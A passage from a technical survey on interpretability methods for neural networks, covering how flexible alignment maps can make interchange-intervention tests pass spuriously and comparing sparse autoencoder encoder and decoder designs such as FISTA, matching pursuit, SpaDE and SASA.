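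A third algorithm copies the first object, a, into a variable and computes the answer from it in one step. For this algorithm, IIA stayed near 50% with all three maps. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activation among 1.28 million samples, so the activations probably still contained the identity of a. When they trained the map on only 1,000 copies, it reached an IIA above 99% on those copies, but with the full training set it never exceeded 55%, even on the training data. Their explanation is that a larger map might have succeeded. The low IIA therefore probably reflects this map's capacity more than the algorithm, which makes it weak evidence that the test can still reject a wrong hypothesis.

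In networks with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, with interventions in the first layer and eight coordinates for each variable. An untrained network has not learned to compare shapes, so the high IIA must have come mostly from the map. As the network trained, simpler maps gradually reached an IIA similar to that of the most complex map.

In the indirect object identification task, a language model has to complete sentences like "Ann and Bob went to the shop. Bob gave a coin to" with "Ann". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other name. If we copy the variable's value from a sentence in which the first person gives into the sentence about Ann and Bob, the algorithm's answer changes from "Ann" to "Bob".

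Sutter and colleagues tested this on openly available Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the 160-million and 410-million-parameter models learned the task. Yet with reversible networks as alignment maps, IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. The fully trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which fail the task, aligned less well than their untrained versions, but the researchers could still fit the algorithm to them.

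A model can pass the intervention test for a task that it fails. If we copy nothing, φ⁻¹ undoes φ, and the model gives its usual wrong answer. But IIA is measured after a copy, when φ⁻¹ can send the activation to a point from which the later layers produce the right name. This only requires the model to preserve enough information about the sentence for the map to determine that name.

### What carries over to autoencoders

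These results are about alignment maps, which differ from sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder is not trained on an algorithm's answers. Its reconstructions are usually imperfect, it often has many more latents than the activation has dimensions, and its loss rewards sparsity. Theorem 1 therefore does not imply that an autoencoder will learn a code that passes intervention tests for the wrong reasons.

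The results do show that invertibility doesn't ensure that an autoencoder finds a model's causal variables. A reversible network reconstructs every activation exactly, but its coordinates can still correspond to variables that the model being studied doesn't compute with.

Interchange interventions are more informative when the autoencoder is fixed before the test. The digit-interleaved code would fail a test for the variable a alone, because copying its only latent also copies b. The rescaled code would fail if later layers depended on the size of the first variable, but pass if they depended only on whether it was active. The test protects less against such codes when it also serves as supervision, as it does if a researcher adds IIA to the loss, or trains a hundred nonlinear autoencoders and keeps the one with the highest IIA.

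In practice, an interchange intervention also requires a hypothesis about what the variable is and how the output depends on it, and nobody has one for most of the thousands of latents in an autoencoder.

### Untrained networks as a control

The simplest safeguard is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If IIA is just as high there, a high IIA on the trained network is no evidence that the network learned the algorithm. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer reversible map had nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, and even before training began, so it would fail this control. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its IIA followed the model's accuracy on the task.

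When this map scores high on the untrained network, the trained one may still have the variable, but the map is too powerful for the test to tell. Subtracting the untrained network's score from the trained one's doesn't fix this. For the two smallest Pythia models, the result would be negative, because their untrained versions aligned better. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activations collapse towards a few directions, which makes information harder for the map to reach.

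### Accuracy against complexity

Another proposal is to report IIA for maps of increasing complexity instead of just one. In the 410-million-parameter model, only deeper reversible maps reached perfect IIA at the start of training, but maps with one or two layers eventually did too. This suggests that training put the variable into a form easier to use, which is a more interesting result than the deepest map's perfect score.

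Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had much the same debate about probes, since a powerful probe may compute a property that the network doesn't store, as in the Othello example. Three proposals addressed this problem without settling the debate. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed comparing a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on arbitrary labels, which it can get right only by memorising. Pimentel and colleagues proposed reporting the whole trade-off between accuracy and complexity. Voita and Titov measured how briefly the labels can be described given the activations, which penalises probes that are hard to learn.

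Intervention tests were supposed to improve on probes by showing what the network does with a representation, but a flexible map undermines this. In the circuit that copies R, the intervention changes the output only through a calculation in the map, just as a powerful probe does its own calculation.

The trade-off also has no obvious stopping point. The simplest map that works is not necessarily the right one, and there is no agreed way to weigh a few points of IIA against an extra layer. Restricting the map to be linear does not rule out overfitting, because a rotation of a layer with 1,024 neurons has about 524,000 free parameters. In the Pythia experiments, the linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which Sutter and colleagues interpret as a sign that the map may have partly learned the task. They find it intuitive that the close match between linear IIA and task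 accuracy supports linear representation, but say they cannot justify this formally. They advise using linear maps if there is reason to expect linear features, and otherwise investigating the trade-off case by case.

### Inputs the map has not seen

The alignment maps in these experiments did well on new pairs of inputs, so they had not just memorised the training examples, but the new inputs came from the same source as the old ones. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the name experiment with different names in the training and test sets, IIA on the test set was low. The map had apparently learned something specific to the training names rather than a variable that works for any name.

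This is the most useful reply because it tests whether the hypothesised variable helps us predict anything. But a failure is still ambiguous, because the network may have a general variable that the map missed because it was trained on too few names. Success also applies only to the kind of change we tested, so a map that works for new names might still fail for longer sentences.

Geiger and colleagues centre their philosophical defence of causal abstraction on generalisation. They connect Theorem 1 to Putnam and Searle's old argument that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if we may match physical states to computational states however we like. Chalmers replied that the parts of the system and the causal relations between them also have to match. An unrestricted alignment map can meet those stricter conditions, so Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as an even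 stronger argument of the same kind.

They nevertheless accept its conclusion. In their view, if we allow arbitrary maps, a network that meets the theorem's conditions does implement every such algorithm, because we can use each map to control the network and to work out what would happen if a variable had a different value. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. Besides explaining the behaviour we have already observed, we usually want to predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, and we are unlikely to be able to do that with a contrived map.

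Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who can judge whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, show the same relation. If the child really compares the items in each pair and then compares the results, the child should also succeed with pairs of arrows that point up or down, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. If the child fails, our explanation was wrong or too broad. For language models, they cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in a different currency.

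The defence is persuasive about what explanations are for, but it leaves "implements" with very little meaning. Nearly everything a researcher wants to know when asking whether a network uses a variable now depends on what makes a good explanation. Geiger and colleagues allow that the right restriction on maps may differ between systems and tasks, so their account doesn't tell us which one to choose. They are also somewhat reassured that contrived maps are hard to find, and write that reversible networks with several layers could not learn them. That is true for the algorithm that copies the first object, but such networks learned the maps for the equality algorithms and the name task without much trouble.

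### Latents that track one concept but change several

All these experiments used alignment maps trained for a particular hypothesis. Mueller and colleagues, whose labelled sentences the previous section described, intervened on the latents of sparse autoencoders in two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B. These autoencoders had not been trained for a particular hypothesis. By standard correlation-based measures, most latents were informative about only one concept, although a simple classifier generally needed about ten latents to recover a concept as well as it could.

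Since the latents seemed so specific, Mueller and colleagues expected that changing one would mostly leave the other concepts unchanged. For each value of a concept, such as positive sentiment, they took the latent most strongly correlated with that value and set its activation to five times the highest seen in the training data. They added back the autoencoder's original reconstruction error so that only the edit could affect the model. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much each concept had changed.

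A selectivity score summarises the result by dividing the change in the intended concept by the total change in all the others. The table gives the average score for three types of autoencoder, including the shift autoencoder from the previous section. The correlation is between two of the concept values in the autoencoder's training data.

| Autoencoder | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.1 | Pythia-70M, correlation 0.9 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.1 | Gemma 2 2B, correlation 0.9 |
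|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A score of 0.29 means the side effects together were more than three times as large as the intended effect. No single side effect needs to be that large, because the score adds up the changes in several other concepts. The best latents were much more selective than average, with scores of up to 1.29, so some concepts were fairly easy to change separately.

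Mueller and colleagues tested whether the latents interfere with one another by changing two at once and comparing the result with the sum of their separate effects. The sum predicted the combined effect almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.98, so each latent had its own predictable set of side effects. In the rescaled code, the effect of one latent depends on the value of the other, so that code would probably fail the test. The test may therefore be worth running on nonlinear autoencoders.

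The study probably overstates how badly the latents behave in normal use. Setting a latent to five times its training maximum can push an activation far outside its usual range, whereas an interchange intervention copies only values that occur on actual inputs. The probes may also be less reliable on such extreme activations. The researchers considered only four concepts, in sentences generated from a simple grammar. Also, the latent that best tracks a concept in the input may not be the right one to edit. Mueller and colleagues cite Arad and colleagues, who found little overlap between the latents that detect a concept and those that control its use in the output. But that finding is also a reason not to infer a latent's causal role from the inputs that activate it.

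### The best sparse code depends on the data

Even with an ordinary linear decoder, a latent can track one concept but change two when we intervene on it. Suppose a layer represents "this text is in German" and "this text is about law" as perpendicular unit vectors. The model uses the first to choose the language of the next word and the second to choose the topic. These are its causal variables whatever text we feed it.

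Suppose we train an autoencoder with two latents on only German texts, half of them about law. If the latents stand for "German" and "law", legal texts activate both and the others activate one, so the average L0 is 1.5. The sparsity penalty favours a combined latent, as it did with the pairs of shapes in the first section. With one latent for "German and about law" and another for German texts on other subjects, the average L0 falls to 1 and the average L1 falls from 1.5 to about 1.2.

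The first of these latents is active exactly when a text is about law, so it would get a perfect score as a detector of legal texts. But if we switch it off, the activation also loses the information that the text is in German. The intervention reveals this problem because we know to check both topic and language. If we measured only the effect on topic, the latent would pass.

In a different collection, where half of the texts are German novels and half are English contracts, the best two latents are "German" and "law", with an average L0 of 1, even though the language model is the same. A sparse code needs few active latents because it relies on which features occur together in the training text, while the causal variables depend on what the model's later layers do with the activation.

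This can't fully explain the side effects that Mueller and colleagues found, because they were also large when the concepts were only weakly correlated. Still, it shows why a perfectly accurate and very sparse description of the activations may not list the variables the model uses. Retraining the autoencoder on different text can change the description even when the model stays the same.

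## Nonlinear encoders with a linear decoder

The mildest constraint on a nonlinear autoencoder is a linear decoder with an unrestricted encoder, so that z = E(x) and x̂ = W_d z + b_d. This rules out both codes from the worked examples, because each needs a nonlinear decoder.

### What a linear decoder cannot undo

The digit-interleaved code packs a and b into one latent. With a linear decoder, a single latent can only move the reconstruction along a straight line, but a and b fill a square. If they are independent and evenly spread, a line can explain at most half of their variance, whatever the encoder does.

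The rescaled code leaves (z₁, 0) and (0, z₂) unchanged. To reconstruct those activations, a linear decoder must have the two original feature directions as its columns. But the code for (2, 3) is (0.5, 3), so the decoder adds 0.5 times the first direction instead of 2 times.

A more powerful encoder can't get around this. For a given dictionary and activation, no encoder can achieve a loss below the minimum, over all codes z, of

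‖x − W_d z − b_d‖² + λ h(z)

and the best possible encoder just returns the code that reaches this minimum. Extra layers in the encoder can improve the search for codes, but they can't change what a code means to the decoder.

### The amortisation gap

Solving this minimisation from scratch for every activation is slow, so a sparse autoencoder predicts the code in one step, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the code the encoder predicts and the best code for the same dictionary.

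The three colours from the first section show how this gap arises. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), with at most two active at once. Suppose a one-layer encoder uses the same three directions as its weights. Pure red gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into the correct code (1, 0, 0). Yellow, which is full red plus full green, lies at (1/2, √3/2) and gives 0.5, 0.5 and −1. ReLU turns these into (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right latents active but at half their correct values. Doubling the weights would fix yellow but make pure red twice as strong as it should be.

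O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that no choice of weights avoids this when there are more features than dimensions and any two features can be active together. Suppose feature i is active alone with value 1. Before the ReLU, latent i must then receive 1, and every other latent must receive zero or less. If feature j is also active, latent i must still receive 1. The encoder is linear before the ReLU, so latent i receives the 1 from feature i plus whatever it would receive from feature j alone, which is zero or less. The contribution from feature j must therefore be exactly zero. The same holds for every pair, so presenting the N features one at a time must give an N × N matrix of latent inputs with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank N, but a matrix computed linearly from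 M-dimensional activations has rank at most M, which is less than N.

One hidden layer is enough to solve the colour example. The amount of red is exactly

ReLU(x₁ + |x₂|/√3)

and a hidden layer can compute |x₂| as ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂). The formula gives 1 for pure red, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for yellow and −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 for pure green.

The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible sparse code, so it leaves open how large the errors are on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues point out that it is compatible with earlier proofs that one-layer encoders usually find the active features when the codes are random and the weights start close to the true dictionary. But the difference between linear and nonlinear methods could be large at the scale of language models, where a typical transformer layer has around 4,096 dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues,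 2026) estimates that for a million concepts with 100 active at a time, nonlinear methods need about 920 dimensions to recover the code, while linear ones need about 20,000.

### One layer, several layers or a fresh search

O'Neill and colleagues compared encoders on artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the true features and their best-matching latents. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than a one-layer encoder when both were trained directly on the true codes. When the researchers instead supplied the true dictionary and trained only on reconstruction, the multilayer encoders were again nearly 10% better, and optimising the code separately for each input did best.

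The results were less clear when the methods also had to learn the dictionary, as they do in practice. The multilayer encoder's codes were only slightly better than the one-layer encoder's, although its dictionary was about 10% closer to the true one. Classical sparse coding, which searches for each code from scratch during training as well, recovered the codes more than 10% better than the other methods.

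They then trained three autoencoders on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, with 16,896 latents each. The multilayer encoder had a lower error than the one-layer encoder (0.055 against 0.061) with fewer active latents (31 against 36), though twice as many of its latents never fired. They also scored 500 latents from each autoencoder by how well a written explanation of each latent predicted when it would fire, much as Abraham did with deep autoencoders. The median score was 0.83 for the multilayer encoder and about 0.6 for the one-layer encoder and sparse coding. O'Neill and colleagues say they don't know why the multilayer encoder did so much better, and suspect their sparse coding was poorly tuned.

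Bricken and colleagues kept their encoder simple because a stronger one might find features that the transformer doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider a simple encoder too restrictive, since activations result from many rounds of nonlinear computation. Their scores show that a stronger encoder doesn't necessarily make latents harder to describe, but not whether the transformer uses the features it finds. In the colour example, a later layer can't get the amount of red from a weighted sum. It would have to compute something like |x₂| itself, and only an intervention could show whether the network does so.

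### New combinations of familiar features

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, so it may fail on new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data. The first feature was active only alongside features from one half of the feature list during training, and only alongside features from the other half in the test. The task was to tell from the encoder's code whether the first feature's value was above 0.5.

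An algorithm called FISTA searched for each code. It starts from zero and repeatedly adjusts all the latents together to reduce the error, shrinking them towards zero after each step. With the true dictionary, FISTA answered about 97% of the test cases correctly, even with 10,000 features, so the activations contained enough information. When it also had to learn the dictionary, FISTA with up to 500 features still beat a linear probe (92% against 83%), but with 10,000 features its codes had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the true ones. The codes of ordinary sparse autoencoders were no more useful for this task than the raw activations. With 100 features, FISTA's correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 samples, while TopK and ReLU autoencoders levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 samples.

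Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA to test whether the encoder or the dictionary was the main problem. In most cases this barely helped. The correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 when FISTA learned its own dictionary. They conclude that the dictionary is the main problem, because many of its directions are wrong.

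The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. With 100 features, the TopK autoencoder learned a good dictionary, with an average cosine of 0.93 to the true directions, and FISTA reached a correlation of about 0.87 using that dictionary. But only about half of the latents the encoder activated were correct, so in this case the encoder was the weaker part. An appendix to the same paper also attributes a similar gap to the encoder. At 5,000 features, however, neither the autoencoders nor FISTA learned the right directions.

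Replacing the encoder after training also can't rule out the original encoder as the cause of a bad dictionary. Training fits the dictionary to the codes the encoder produces, so a poor encoder can lead to poor directions that no later search for better codes will fix. O'Neill and colleagues obtained better dictionaries with a multilayer encoder, which is consistent with this.

On real activations, the advantage of searching was small. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used codes from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B for eight text-classification tasks. Average accuracy was 95.8% with FISTA, 94.6% with a TopK autoencoder and 95.6% with a linear probe on the raw activations. These tasks don't test new combinations of concepts, since no public benchmark withholds known combinations in natural text. FISTA is also slow because it needs 100 to 300 steps per input.

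### Matching pursuit

An intermediate option is to choose the latents one at a time. The matching pursuit autoencoder in *From Flat to Hierarchical* finds the dictionary direction that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on what is left, called the residual. Each step is linear in the residual, but the residual depends on the directions already chosen, so the encoder as a whole is nonlinear.

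For example, let the dictionary contain (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and let the true code be (2, 1), so the activation is (2.6, 0.8). An encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each direction gives 2.6 and 2.2, because it counts their overlap twice. Matching pursuit chooses the first direction at 2.6, which leaves (0, 0.8), and then the second at 0.64. The second value no longer includes anything along the first direction, but the first is still too high because it includes part of the second feature, and the encoder never corrects it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues object to this and prefer FISTA, which keeps revising both values and would reach (2, 1), apart from the shrinkage caused by the penalty.

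Matching pursuit suits hierarchies in which a broad concept such as "animal" has a direction perpendicular to those of its subtypes, while the subtypes overlap with one another. After the encoder subtracts a direction, the residual is perpendicular to it, so the next direction chosen tends to come from a different level. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that matching pursuit was the only design tested that preserved structure both within and between levels on artificial trees of concepts. A user can also stop after any number of steps, and each additional step can only lower the error. Autoencoders trained for a fixed number of active latents often perform worse if that number changes later.

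### The region where a latent is active

The encoder also determines the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur et al., 2025) argues that every design therefore assumes something about how the network arranges its concepts, and will miss concepts arranged differently. A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that, along some direction, activations for one concept cluster around 1, those for another cluster around 3, and unrelated activations lie near 0. A ReLU latent can be active only at 3, but it can't be active only at 1. A TopK encoder without offsets can't separate the two concepts, because tripling an activation doesn't change which latents score highest.

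Their alternative, SpaDE, keeps the decoder linear but gives each latent a prototype, a point in activation space. It scores each latent by the squared distance between its prototype and the activation. The sparsemax function then turns the scores into nonnegative values that add up to 1, with exact zeros for distant prototypes. With prototypes at 0, 1 and 3, an activation at 1 has the code (0, 1, 0), and one at 0.5 has the code (0.5, 0.5, 0). The middle latent is now active only around its own cluster.

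Hindupur and colleagues tested the designs on toy data and on activations from real networks. Standard autoencoders failed to isolate concepts that no flat boundary separates, and they struggled when some concepts occupied more dimensions than others. SpaDE recovered concepts that the standard autoencoders missed. But SpaDE also makes assumptions, which fit clusters better than sums of independent features. Its latent values always add up to 1, so each one measures how close the activation is to a prototype rather than how much of a feature is present, and one value can rise only if another falls.

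### When a linear sparse code is unique

Even a perfect search can't recover the right code if several codes are equally good. For a known dictionary, uniqueness depends on its spark, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark is greater than 2k, every activation has at most one exact code with k or fewer nonzero latents. If an activation had two such codes, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and decode to zero, so 2k or fewer columns would be linearly dependent, which contradicts the condition on the spark.

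The dictionary from the first section, with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), has a spark of 3. Codes with one active latent are therefore unique, but codes with two may not be. For example, (2, 0, 1) and (2.6, 0.8, 0) both decode to (2.6, 0.8). Requiring nonnegative values sometimes restores uniqueness, as it does for the three colours, but it doesn't help here because both codes are already nonnegative.

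Real reconstructions are not exact, so codes also need to stay apart by a reasonable distance. The restricted isometry property requires

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖W_d z‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every z with at most 2k nonzero values and some δ below 1. Different codes then can't decode to nearly the same activation unless the codes themselves are similar. For single-latent codes in the example, δ is 0.8, because the two most similar columns have a cosine of 0.8. Neither condition is practical to check for a large dictionary, since there are too many combinations of columns.

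Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace this with a measurable condition. They apply the inequality only to the combined active latents of pairs of activations in the data. They also assume that the latents occur in varied combinations with varied values, and that reconstruction error is low on every activation. Two autoencoders that meet these conditions must have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to the order and signs of the latents, and the difference goes to zero as the error does. While checking the proof in Lean, a language for formal proofs, Nelson and colleagues found that one of their original assumptions was too weak and corrected it.

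However, the error has to be very low. With 40 active latents, as in their experiments, the theorem requires every error to be shorter than 1% of the longest activation, even if all the other quantities are as favourable as possible. The autoencoders they trained on a language model had typical errors of around 40%. The theorem therefore explains what would make training runs agree, but doesn't guarantee that current autoencoders will.

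### Disagreement between training runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Features varied more between runs for TopK autoencoders than for ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty.

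Nelson and colleagues tried to reduce this disagreement in three steps. They first let latents take negative values, so that one latent could represent both a direction and its opposite. They then added a penalty that pushed the dictionary towards their version of restricted isometry. Finally, they replaced the one-layer encoder with one that refines its code five times. The table shows results for artificial data and for layer 12 of Pythia-160M, both with 768 dimensions, 4,096 latents and 40 active at a time. Overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, after matching latents by direction.

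| Autoencoder | Artificial data, error | Artificial data, overlap | Pythia-160M, error | Pythia-160M, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.11 | 0.166 | 0.40 |
| With negative values | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.177 | 0.63 |
| With dictionary penalty as well | 0.318 | 0.49 | 0.179 | 0.53 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.148 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, allowing negative values raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.49, partly because the true codes contained negative values. The five-step encoder reduced the error to nearly zero, and its runs agreed almost perfectly. On the language model, the same encoder again had the lowest error, but its runs agreed the least. An autoencoder with lower reconstruction error therefore hasn't necessarily found a more reproducible set of latents.

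Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. Another possibility is that real activations have many sparse codes of similar quality, and a stronger encoder can use more of them. One of their results fits this second explanation, though it doesn't establish which is right. When they kept the Pythia dictionaries but replaced each encoder with a search run on each input, agreement between runs fell for all four designs, from 0.63 to 0.40 for the one with negative values. If several codes are almost equally good, a thorough search may switch between them because of small differences in the dictionary, while a simple encoder may settle on one more consistently.

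### Feature absorption

Different training runs can also converge on the same wrong code. Suppose a network represents "starts with S" as (1, 0) and "is the word 'short'" as (0, 1). The word "short" has both features, so its activation is (1, 1), while other words that start with S have the activation (1, 0). If the autoencoder has one latent for each feature, the code for "short" is also (1, 1), so its L0 and L1 norms are both 2.

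Changing the second latent's direction to (0.71, 0.71) allows a sparser code. The code for "short" is then (0, 1.41), which lowers L0 to 1 and L1 to about 1.41. Reconstruction is still perfect, and the codes for the other S words don't change. But the latent for "starts with S" no longer fires on "short", even though the feature is present. This is called feature absorption, because the latent for the specific feature (the child) has absorbed the general feature (the parent). *A is for Absorption* (Chanin et al., 2024) found latents in language models that seemed to track a word's first letter but failed to fire on some words starting with that letter.

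This is a special case of the combined latents in the previous section, and it is easy to miss. If "short" makes up one in a hundred S words, the parent latent is right on the other 99%, and the examples that activate it most strongly all look correct. A researcher who switches off the parent latent on "short" will see no effect, because it is already zero there, and may wrongly conclude that the network ignores the word's first letter.

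A better encoder doesn't prevent absorption. The absorbed code has a lower loss, so a perfect search would select it, and even a one-layer encoder can compute it with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(1.41x₂). If the dictionary contained the absorbed direction, matching pursuit would also select it first, because that direction matches the activation for "short" exactly. However, matching pursuit's results on artificial hierarchies suggest that training with it may be less likely to produce such a direction.

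The theorem of Nelson and colleagues doesn't help either. It requires that, for each latent, some pair of activations has only that latent in common. The correct code doesn't meet this condition, because any two activations for "short" also share "starts with S". The absorbed code can meet it, so every training run might learn the absorbed code, and perfect agreement between runs would not reveal the problem.

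### What a linear decoder costs

A linear decoder still has to split a curved feature, such as the circle of days, over several latents. A better encoder can choose among those latents more accurately, but it can't merge them into one latent for the angle.

The ban on multiplication can also be wrong. It excludes the rescaled code by assuming that each variable contributes to the activation independently of the others. Suppose a network's variables were w₁ and w₂, and it stored w₁(1 + w₂) along one direction and w₂ along another. For w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, the activation would be 2 times the first direction plus 3 times the second, exactly as in the original example. With a linear decoder, the code would again be (2, 3), but its first latent would now mix w₁ and w₂. If a researcher set the second latent to zero, the first direction would keep its value of 2, although setting w₂ itself to zero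 would reduce it to 0.5. Because the activations are the same in both cases, we can't use reconstruction error or L0 to determine which pair of variables the network uses.

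## Decoders with restricted nonlinearity

A linear decoder spreads a curved feature over several latents, while an unrestricted decoder allows latents that match nothing in the network. Among the designs between these extremes, some reserve a small subspace for each feature, some let each latent trace its own curve, and some allow products of two numbers but nothing more complicated. Whether a design excludes the two codes in the worked examples depends on where it allows nonlinearity.

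### One gate for a small subspace

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep the decoder linear but apply sparsity to groups of latents. In their design, which they call SASA, the latents come in K groups of r. For each group, the encoder computes r numbers,

p_k = E_k x

and a gate keeps the s groups with the longest vectors p_k. The numbers in those groups pass through unchanged, including negative ones, and the gate sets all the others to zero. The decoder then adds up the active groups,

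x̂ = Σ D_k p_k

where each D_k is a matrix with r columns.

For the circle of days, one group can hold the two numbers (cos θ, sin θ). This vector has length one for every θ, so the same gate opens for every day, and times between days cause no error.

Features differ in how many dimensions they need, so the loss penalizes the nuclear norm of each product D_k E_k. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along perpendicular directions. The penalty pushes singular values to zero, as an L1 penalty does with latents, so a group can use fewer than r dimensions.

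Dalili and Mahdavi also work out how many single directions an ordinary autoencoder would need for such a feature. Suppose that the feature fills a patch of a sphere of radius t in d dimensions, and that at most k latents can be active for it. If k is less than d, rebuilding every point to within ε takes at least

N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

directions, where C does not depend on ε. Counting explains the exponent. N directions form at most N^k combinations of k directions. Each combination spans a k-dimensional subspace, and the points within ε of that subspace make up a fraction of the sphere proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). Together, the combinations have to cover the patch, so N^k (ε/t)^(d−k) cannot fall below some constant.

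For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1, so ten times the accuracy requires ten times as many directions, as in the earlier count for the days of the week. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 5, so ten times the accuracy multiplies the bound by 100,000. With three active latents, that factor falls to 10, and with six, a fixed set of six directions reconstructs every value of the feature exactly.

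The bound is less of a concern for the features that researchers have found in language models. A helix is a curve and doesn't fill a patch of a sphere, so the number of directions it needs grows only in proportion to 1/ε. An ordinary autoencoder with 120 active latents can also use several of them for one feature. But a low limit on active latents did cause splitting in a test on artificial data. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced the number of active latents in a TopK autoencoder from 64 to 32, the number of latents that carried 90% of a 16-dimensional feature rose from about 32 to about 647, while the number for four-dimensional features stayed near 8.

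An L1 penalty encourages splitting even without a tight budget. If a decoder already has one direction for each axis of a feature's subspace, adding any other direction within the subspace provably lowers the loss. This result generalises the (0.6, 0.8) example from the first section, but the proof does not cover TopK.

For SASA, they prove the opposite in an idealised case where the data contain one feature, spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in d dimensions. If r is at least d, one group is active per input and the penalty weight is below t²/d, every optimal solution sends almost all inputs to the same group, and that group's matrix D_k E_k spans exactly the feature's subspace. Splitting the sphere among groups would increase the penalty, because the inputs to each group would still vary in all d directions and each group would need its own copy of the matrix. The theorem does not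 cover activations that mix several features.

SASA excludes both worked codes because its decoder is linear. But the individual latents inside a group have no fixed meaning. If we rotate a group's coordinates and rotate the columns of D_k to match, the reconstruction, the lengths that control the gate and the nuclear norm stay the same. So when two variables share a group, the loss does not determine which mixtures of them the latents represent. Dalili and Mahdavi accept that finding a subspace does not provide interpretable coordinates within it.

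They tested SASA on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 4,096 groups of six latents and 20 groups active at a time. The ordinary autoencoders also had 24,576 latents in total, with 120 active. For each measure, the table compares SASA with the best of three ordinary designs.

| Measure | SASA | Best ordinary design |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive performance kept when reconstructions replace activations | 98.7% | 99.7% |
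| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption in ten concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy in identifying a member of a family | 86.2% | 68.9% |
| Accuracy of written explanations in predicting activity | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, colours and countries. To measure how well the code identified a family's members, Dalili and Mahdavi chose the one group, or up to six ordinary latents, that best detected the family. They then trained a linear classifier on those numbers to tell which member, such as Tuesday, was present. The latents that best detect a family may not be the ones that distinguish its members, so the test favours SASA, which keeps six related numbers together.

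A group does not always correspond to one feature. One group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, with each category in its own region of the group's six-dimensional space. The nuclear-norm penalty also shrinks groups only partly. On artificial data, it reduced the effective number of dimensions in groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, although one would have been enough. Narrower groups would limit how much the latents can mix, but they also lose much of the benefit. With two latents per group instead of six, absorption in the concept families rose from 23.9% to 43.4%, almost as high as in the best ordinary design.

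The intervention results are good evidence that the groups affect the model's output. In Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi removed the part of the activation in the subspace of a group for months. The probability that the next word was a month name fell from 86.1% to 40.9%, while removing other subspaces left it at 84.7% or more. Adding a vector for the group, at the stronger of two settings, raised the probability from 5.6% to 78.7% on prompts where a month was unlikely. The groups for weekdays gave similar results. These edits act on a whole group, so they do not test the individual latents inside it.

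### A separate curve for each latent

SASA still uses two latents for the circle. An additive decoder can use one for a curve, because it has the form

x̂ = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + … + f_n(z_n)

where each f_i turns one number into a vector. If f_i(z_i) is z_i times a fixed direction, this is an ordinary linear decoder. But f_i can also trace a helix, so that a single latent holds the year. A closed circle is slightly harder. One latent can hold the angle, but a continuous encoder cannot assign it all the way around, so the value has to jump somewhere, for example between Sunday and Monday.

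Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, proved that an additive decoder can recover the true variables from reconstruction alone, without requiring sparsity or independence. They assume that the data come from an additive function of the variables, and that this function and its inverse have continuous second derivatives. The learned decoder must be additive and equally smooth, with as many latents as there are variables. The encoder must be continuous, and reconstruction must be perfect. The variables can depend on one another, but their values must fill a region of space.

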